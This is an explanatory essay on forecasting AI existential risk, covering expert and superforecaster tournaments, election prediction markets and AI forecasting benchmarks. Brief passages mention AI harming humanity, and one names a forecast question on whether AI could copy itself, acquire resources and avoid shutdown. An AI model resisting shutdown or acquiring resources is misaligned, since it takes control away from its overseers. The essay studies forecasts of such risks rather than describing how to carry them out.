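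Months of argument changed little. The AI experts' median halved from 6% in the private forecasts at the start. The superforecasters' median also fell, from 0.5%, so they didn't move towards the experts. Karger says the experts may have responded to the news at the time rather than to the arguments. Dropouts may also have affected the result, since 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out, according to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other.

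The two groups did agree on giving AI the largest share of an additional $10,000 and of 100 new researchers. The one exception came after the tournament, when participants divided an imaginary $50 billion from scratch and the superforecasters put nuclear war first. The gap between their forecasts therefore matters less than it seems for some decisions, but it matters a lot for others. Matt Clancy, the economist from the debate on explosive growth, found that his estimates of the value of science depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used.

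### Why the groups disagree

The experts may have been unusually worried to begin with. FRI recruited them through universities and companies, but also through organisations working on existential risk and public calls such as *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, posted on a forum for effective altruists. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

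Karger replies that the experts' forecasts were similar to those in earlier surveys. This is only mildly reassuring, because people choose whether to answer surveys too. He adds that the most worried experts may have been too busy to take part, and recalls three superforecasters who declined because they thought the risks too small to be worth their time. Their absence would have made the remaining superforecasters more worried than average. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned, so the expert median depends a good deal on who counts as an expert. This pattern may be because the safety arguments are persuasive, or because worried people are more likely to read them.

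The superforecasters may have known too little about AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, wrote that many of the others saw recent progress as the same kind of hype that had led to past disappointments. He couldn't get them to look closely enough to understand why he disagreed. Their forecasts were also hard to reconcile with each other. They expected "advanced" AI, defined by a list of capabilities, by 2060, but gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 AI would be a cheap and complete substitute for human labour or transform the world as much as such a substitute would. The wording of the question seems to have affected their answers, as it did in the surveys of AI researchers.

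The superforecasters' expectation of slower AI progress explains only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that such AI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because only some participants answered.) The assumption reduces the ratio between the groups' medians only from about nine to six, so most of the disagreement is about what would happen after such AI arrives.

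Here the superforecasters relied on precedent. For natural risks such as asteroids, which have a long record, both groups put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 0.004%, so the experts weren't simply gloomier about everything. But AI has no such record, and people can choose very different precedents for it. Sceptics pointed out that the world usually changes slowly, and that killing all but 5,000 people would be extraordinarily difficult. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara, and that perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes. More worried forecasters replied that AI could kill people without hunting them down, for example by removing oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding.

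The difficulty of reaching the last survivors is a good reason to think extinction is much less likely than catastrophe. But a catastrophe doesn't require killing everyone, so this difficulty doesn't explain why the experts' median probability for catastrophe is still almost six times the superforecasters'.

Karger and colleagues offer the psychological explanation that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when nobody will be able to embarrass them with the right answer. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were. Both findings fit the explanation, but it could also apply to the sceptics, who won't be embarrassed by a wrong forecast for 2100 either.

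Reciprocal scoring also seems to favour the sceptics, since the people who best predicted others' forecasts tended to give lower risks. The top-scoring fifth of the AI experts gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, but that group had only five people. The superforecasters scored better mainly because they were good at predicting each other. They are a small community whose members talk a lot, so their skill at this may have little to do with the future of AI.

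People may not be able to express such small probabilities reliably. FRI asked members of the public the same questions, and their median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between those of the two groups in the tournament. It then showed them the probabilities of some rare events, such as a death by lightning, and the median dropped to one in 30 million. When FRI later removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number on the new list. FRI hadn't tried this on the experts or the superforecasters when Karger gave the interview. They should be less suggestible, but the public's median fell by a factor of 600,000, so even a smaller effect could matter.

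Some participants doubted the quality of the debate. In a comment quoted under Hadshar's summary, one person says FRI counted them as a superforecaster when they weren't really one. Another recalls people who thought an event was more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050. A few incoherent answers would barely change a median of 88 forecasts, but poor discussion could explain why so few people changed their minds. Participants also complained about anonymous text threads, waits of a week or more for a reply, and having to divide their attention among 59 questions. Karger accepts that the format may have been wrong, and says FRI tested the complaint by running a smaller, more intensive debate.

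### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes that debate, which took place in April and May 2023. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were experts worried about AI, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy and people in effective altruism. They read background material, argued online and on video calls, and searched for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change somebody's mind about the risk up to 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

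The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments hadn't caused their changes. FRI had picked people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap doesn't show how much experts in general disagree. The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap. Karger says he has seen no evidence that 1,000 hours would have resolved the disagreement when 50 to 100 had not.

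One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance by 2030 and said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. The worried group would become somewhat less worried if years passed without such a finding. Even so, FRI expected one of its top cruxes to narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2. Progress on most AI capabilities and near-term economic effects, which people argue about constantly, were even weaker cruxes.

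The two sides were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking. Over the next 1,000 years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance to a group of very bad outcomes from AI, and the worried group gave 40%. In the tournament, too, the ratio between the groups' forecasts shrank over longer periods. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics.

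Much of the disagreement is therefore about speed, but not all of it, because the 1,000-year question also counted outcomes short of extinction, such as a large fall in population or wellbeing. Sceptics could accept those without accepting the worried group's scenario. FRI also found that the worried participants trusted theoretical arguments with many steps more than the sceptics did, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. This is the same difficulty as with Hickman's chains of probabilities, except that a demonstration of extinction would also come too late.

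### Scoring the early questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) sets out the probabilities that each group had given to what happened in AI:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
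|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. Multiplying the ratios between the columns gives a ratio of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. That would be overwhelming evidence if the four results were independent, but the surprisingly fast improvement of language models could account for all of them.

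Domain experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on two questions outside AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. So specialists may simply expect faster progress in their own field than generalists do, which happened to be right for AI.

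Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both did much better than the public, but they didn't beat assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts made them much more accurate, but still didn't beat assuming the trend would continue.

FRI had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their long-range forecasts. In 2024, Karger had predicted a muddled result because people with high and low estimates of AI risk had made similar forecasts for the next few years. If both groups predict the same near future, their accuracy about it can't show whose estimate of the risk is better. The lack of a correlation is therefore not evidence that the true risk lies halfway between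 0.38% and 3%, or even between them at all.

The errors about AI progress matter because the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk depended partly on expecting slow progress. Their answers to a survey after the tournament imply roughly a 1% risk of extinction by 2100 if human-level AI is certain by 2070. That is a few times higher than before, but the experts' figure also rises, to 6%. Someone who accepts that the superforecasters were wrong about the speed of AI can still reasonably share their doubts about whether it would kill everyone.

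A later set of forecasts came closer. In Epoch AI's survey for 2025, the median forecast on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasts were still too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks (60%, against a result of 72.6%), and on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills (by 20 points). But these forecasters were predicting only a year ahead, while the tournament's participants had to predict two or three years ahead.

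FRI's newer panel of experts makes repeated predictions about AI progress, which should show when people change their minds and what changes them. The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists, to which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, the result would favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, so they would get very little credit for being right.

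## Prediction markets and AI forecasters

FRI used its own funds to pay its forecasters for accuracy, whereas forecasters in a prediction market bet against each other. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so people read a price of 60 cents as a 60% probability. Traders who think the chance is 75% expect to make 15 cents on each contract, so they buy, which pushes the price up. Traders who think the chance is 50% bet the other way, which pushes the price down. Nobody has to identify the best forecasters in advance, because people who know more should be willing to bet more, and people who keep losing run out of money.

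A prediction market's accuracy depends on traders having enough to gain from correcting its errors. Suppose a contract that pays $1 on an outcome that is certain to happen trades at 95 cents with a year to go. Buying it returns 5.3%, and a trader who can earn that from a safe bond has no reason to buy it. Betting limits also weaken the incentive. The American site PredictIt long capped bets at $850. At 90 cents, that buys 944 contracts, so even a trader who is certain to win makes only about $94 before fees.

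### Betting on elections

In the Asterisk essay *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem* (2024), Jeremiah Johnson argues that informed traders have failed to correct prices in the most popular prediction markets. News organisations had called the US presidential election for Joe Biden by 7 November 2020, but well into December, contracts on Biden winning Georgia, Michigan, Arizona and Pennsylvania still cost only about 90 cents.

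Johnson uses a PredictIt market on the Electoral College margin of victory to test whether traders thought Donald Trump's lawsuits had a 10% chance of succeeding. If traders had been pricing in the lawsuits, they would have bet on a narrow Trump win. Most of the money against Biden was instead on Trump winning by 280 or more electoral votes, at prices as high as 9 cents in late November. A margin that large takes at least 409 of the 538 votes. Trump had 232, and winning all four of those states in court would have brought him to 295, a margin of 52.

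Johnson's other example from 2020 is less clear-cut. The betting site MyBookie gave Trump a 53% chance of re-election but made Biden the favourite in every swing state, with 69% in Wisconsin, 66% in Pennsylvania and 60% in Arizona. Johnson calls this a chance for free profit, but the profit wasn't guaranteed, because a candidate can be the underdog in each of several states and still be likely to win enough of them. That requires the states to split between the candidates, however, and swing states mostly move together, so Trump's national price was probably too high.

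FiveThirtyEight, which forecast elections with a statistical model, scored better on the 2022 midterms than the prediction markets PredictIt and Polymarket and the play-money market Manifold. Only Metaculus, which takes no bets, did better, and FiveThirtyEight would have come first if the scorer had used another version of its model. Johnson finds the markets' result embarrassing because traders could have copied the odds that FiveThirtyEight had been publishing for months.

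Johnson's explanation is that many people bet out of loyalty. Sports fans overestimate their own team's chances, and the keenest fans overestimate them most. Supporters of a politician may do the same, and buying the most extreme contract is the best way to show support. This would also explain the MyBookie odds, since national markets attract far more casual bettors than state ones. But Johnson has little direct evidence about bettors' motives, and it consists largely of the partisan fights in PredictIt's comment sections. People who sincerely believed that fraud had cost Trump a landslide would have placed the same bets.

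Whatever their motives, other traders should have profited by betting against them. Johnson blames fees, betting limits, legal doubts and the absence of hedge funds for the fact that this didn't happen, and notes that even the stock market can fail in this way. The retailer Bed Bath & Beyond still had a market value of about $62 million on the day its bankruptcy made the shares worthless.

Scott Alexander accepts most of this in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 1/29/24* (2024) but thinks the problem is that the markets are immature, and says Goldman Sachs won't hire statisticians to bet $850. He compares real-money markets to solar power in 1990, which was also worse than the alternatives, and is encouraged by the good results of Metaculus and Manifold. He later added an objection from Maxim Lott, who helped create a site that tracks betting odds, that 2022 was unusual and that the markets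 had tied with FiveThirtyEight over all elections. One midterm is a small sample, because the errors in different races tend to go in the same direction.

Busier prediction markets were no more accurate than quiet ones during the 2024 election, which suggests that immaturity may not explain their errors. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) describes the study behind this finding, in which Josh Clinton and TzuFeng Huang examined more than 2,500 markets with over $2 billion in trades in the campaign's last five weeks. The markets favored the right outcome 93% of the time on PredictIt, 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. This measure is crude because it treats a price of 51 cents the same as one of 99. Kalshi and Polymarket also list more unusual questions, such as whether a candidate will say a certain word. After allowing for the type of question, Clinton and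 Huang found no significant difference in accuracy between those two sites, but PredictIt was still more accurate than both.

They also found errors that traders could have corrected without any political knowledge. A contract on Trump and one on Kamala Harris should together cost $1, but on 62 of the last 65 days they didn't, and the mismatches became more common as the election approached. Some may have been too small to profit from after fees, but growth alone hadn't made the markets efficient. The results don't fully support Johnson either, because the national presidential market, where loyal bettors should distort prices the most, was relatively accurate, though its price tended to overshoot and then reverse.

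### Who benefits from the markets

In *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (Asterisk, 2026), Dan Schwarz asks whether prediction markets help anyone other than the bettors. Schwarz built Google's current internal prediction market and was chief technology officer of Metaculus. He now runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasting, so he has a commercial interest in one of his conclusions, that AI will displace the markets. He discloses this in the essay.

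Schwarz started with about 194,000 markets: every market on Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to early March 2026, plus a sample of older Kalshi markets. He removed categories such as sport, cryptocurrency, entertainment and weather, which left 13,500. He then used FutureSearch's tools to sort these into five kinds of public benefit, adjusting the criteria until he was satisfied. That left 6,797 markets he considered potentially useful.

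| Benefit | Example | Markets | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring risks | Will Pakistan strike India by Friday? | 2,821 | $3.8 billion |
| Interpreting news | Does a war make a recession more likely? | 1,647 | $1.25 billion |
| Anticipating policy | Will the US ban TikTok? | 1,710 | $1.42 billion |
| Checking leaders' claims | Will Trump act on a threat to strike Iran? | 184 | $173 million |
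| Producing new information | Which company will have the best AI model? | Dozens on AI | $25 million on AI |

Schwarz thinks risk monitoring works best. Newspapers quote the odds on wars and ceasefires, so they reach shipping companies and energy traders who may never have visited Polymarket. But a story has to be big before enough people bet on it, so the markets follow known risks and rarely reveal new ones. Schwarz originally called this category "early warning" because he first learned about COVID-19 from Metaculus, in February 2020. He told Collier in *Behind the scenes*, an interview about the study, that Asterisk's editors persuaded him to change the name.

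Less dramatic risks attract little money. Kalshi opened in 2021 with weekly questions on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, much as academics had recommended, and the questions drew an average of $8,000 each. Prices in one implied a 3% chance that German cases would pass a certain level. A week later the Omicron variant arrived and cases passed that level. No hospital system or health agency seems to have used the prices.

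In three of the other categories, Schwarz found accurate prices but little sign that anyone needed them. Interest rates, which futures markets and economists already forecast, account for 85% of the volume in markets for interpreting news. Three questions, on a government shutdown, TikTok and a possible head of the Federal Reserve, make up nearly half the volume on policy. Two-thirds of the money in markets on leaders' claims is on the Epstein files. He thinks most highly of 196 markets on tariffs, because businesses can act on the information.

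The AI markets have less than half a percent of the volume in the other four categories, but their questions are a bigger problem. Kalshi's "Best AIs this week?" covers such a short period that even a perfectly accurate price would be of little use to a company choosing a supplier or a government writing a rule. The market also settles bets by the rankings on Arena, a site where users vote for the answers they prefer. Schwarz says AI experts don't consider those rankings a credible measure.

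Schwarz told Collier that better questions would be by far the easiest improvement for Kalshi and Polymarket to make. He says a skilled forecaster's answer to a good question keeps changing as the research goes on, whereas half an hour of searching settles a trivial one. But he says that on questions about AI, the best forecasters are not much better than chance. More useful questions might therefore get less accurate prices.

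### Does more money make prices more accurate?

Schwarz checked the accuracy of prices 7, 30 and 90 days before each market closed, using Brier scores and a measure of calibration. Higher volume was associated with higher accuracy only in markets that lasted 90 days or more, about a quarter of the sample. He found no statistically significant relationship in shorter markets, which is consistent with what Clinton and Huang found in the last weeks of the 2024 campaign. He suggests that experts may take time to arrive, or that a large volume may come from a handful of people making large bets. The useful markets stopped becoming more accurate in early 2025. Their volume peaked at $534 million a month around the 2024 election and is now about $466 million.

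Differences in question difficulty make any such result uncertain. Schwarz compared similar markets on the same site, which helps, but large bets may still be more common on questions that are easier for other reasons. He couldn't compare the betting sites with Metaculus because too few questions overlapped. He told Collier that he believes Metaculus is more accurate, since it does well on harder questions, but that he can't prove it.

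Someone else would also have counted different markets as useful. Schwarz leaves out elections because polls already cover them, and because hardly anyone would act differently if a party's chance of winning the Senate were 45% rather than 41%. He leaves out weather, although he cites research in which a market predicted the 2024 Atlantic hurricane season better than other methods. He even leaves out company earnings, which he says analysts forecast surprisingly badly. Including all of these would raise the useful total, perhaps by a lot, but about 90% of the betting on Kalshi would still be on sport.

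His evidence about demand is weaker, so the study is much better evidence of where the money goes than of who benefits. He judges demand largely by whether news organisations quote the odds, but a company can check a price and reroute a ship without the press reporting it, and a newspaper may quote odds just because readers enjoy them.

### Asking an AI instead

Schwarz ends by predicting that, before the markets reform, the chatbot Claude "will be the only forecaster anyone will ever want to ask". Chatbots already make forecasts whenever someone asks about the risks of a business plan. They can explain their reasoning, answer follow-up questions and discuss subjects that no market covers. He expects readers to prefer Claude's answer to Polymarket's even when it is less accurate. This is a good reason to think people will choose AI over the markets, but it doesn't mean they will be better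 informed.

In the interview, Collier asked whether the benefits of prediction markets justify the gambling and insider trading. Schwarz increasingly thinks they don't, if the aim is only better information. He sees some hope because Polymarket has had a lot of money in it for only about 18 months, and because a headline with "58%" in it makes readers think about probability. Collier likes that too, but isn't sure the news should feel like a gambling app. She also pointed out that prediction markets lack the risk management tools institutional investors expect. Schwarz doubts the markets will get these tools soon, because most of the useful betting is on Polymarket and the company has shown little interest in adding them.

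Collier also asked how AI could replace prediction markets, whose purpose is to combine what many people know. Schwarz answered that a language model does this when it trains on what people have written. Training covers published knowledge, but a market can also reward people for what they haven't written down. They aren't allowed to trade on some of that knowledge, and OpenAI fired an employee for doing so in 2026.

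Alexander expects AI to improve prediction markets more than replace them. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), he argues that people will still need a shared reference when their AIs disagree or when they suspect one of bias. AI traders could also make it cheap to run markets on small questions. One founder told him that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, until the easy profits ran out. If so, AI traders may supply the informed money that Johnson couldn't find.

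### AI against the best human forecasters

Schwarz's prediction is easier to believe if AI forecasts are good, and much better evidence on their quality appeared in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems on questions from public data series and forecasting sites. In July, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The test for the leading system, from Cassi AI, gave a p-value of 0.41, which doesn't show a difference but doesn't establish equality either.

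Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that by October the best AI systems scored 68.8 on ForecastBench's index and superforecasters scored 68.9. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, and a perfect one scores 100. A forecaster who gave 68.9% to everything that happened and 31.1% to everything that didn't would match the superforecasters' score, which is equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.097.

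Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest on the other side, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human score comes from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. They usually discuss questions in teams and keep revising. Its chief executive, Warren Hatch, adds in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the newer AI systems and the superforecasters answered none of the same questions. FRI adjusts for question difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Hatch has invited the AI companies to a contest on identical questions and says none has accepted.

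Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the markets. ForecastBench shows them the current price on some questions, and FRI found that one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line*, a critique from August 2026, calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the price they had seen, and that none demonstrably beat it. This is a problem for the idea that AI will replace markets, because a system that needs a market price to forecast well can't replace the market that produces it.

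Good Judgment's example of human superiority is less persuasive. Before the US interest-rate cut of September 2025, superforecasters put its probability at 100%, while the market-implied probability was in the low 90s. Raising a forecast from 92% to 100% for an event that happens improves the Brier score by only 0.0064.

Metaculus runs a contest that avoids the two largest objections to ForecastBench. A team of ten professional forecasters and a team of ten leading bots answer the same questions in the same season, and in spring 2026 Metaculus hid the professionals' answers so the bots couldn't copy them. It also picked the bot team by results on other questions, so the bots weren't simply the ones that got lucky. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score against the professionals, where zero means the teams did equally well:

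| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better (p = 0.935). Individual professionals still had an edge, with four of the ten beating every bot, but that was down from nine in spring. Combining all 274 bots gave a much worse score of −12.08, so the result applies only to the best systems. Hatch points out that Metaculus's professionals aren't Good Judgment's superforecasters. They are still strong forecasters, and the contest is better evidence of parity than ForecastBench is.

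*Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a bot also won the summer Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, and that no AI had won one of the seasonal Cups before. In July, Metaculus users had put the chance of a bot winning at 15%. Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote during the contest in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that Cups are more like exhibition matches than strict tests. A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot.

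The systems that match the professionals are mostly specialised. They search for evidence in several stages and combine many forecasts. But Schwarz's prediction is about ordinary chatbots. Language models without special tuning scored just over 61 on ForecastBench in October, slightly below the 62.8 scored by ordinary people. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that these models are only about six months behind the specialised systems, and expects them to catch up by the end of the year.

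Parity on ordinary questions may not extend to the conditional questions that matter most for decisions, such as how a policy would change the crime rate. Markets handle these badly because they have to refund every bet if nobody adopts the policy. AI forecasters don't have this problem, but when FRI tested AI about a year ago, it did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at FRI told Alexander that AI was probably still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. To measure forecasts of cause and effect, FRI is using the strategy game Freeciv, in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

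Nobody knows yet whether AI will forecast much better than the best people. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that it won't meaningfully outperform trained human forecasters on geopolitical events such as elections, because most of the remaining error is chance. The results so far are consistent with this, but they would look the same if AI were passing the human level and still improving. In July 2026, Alexander expected the answer to be clear within two years.
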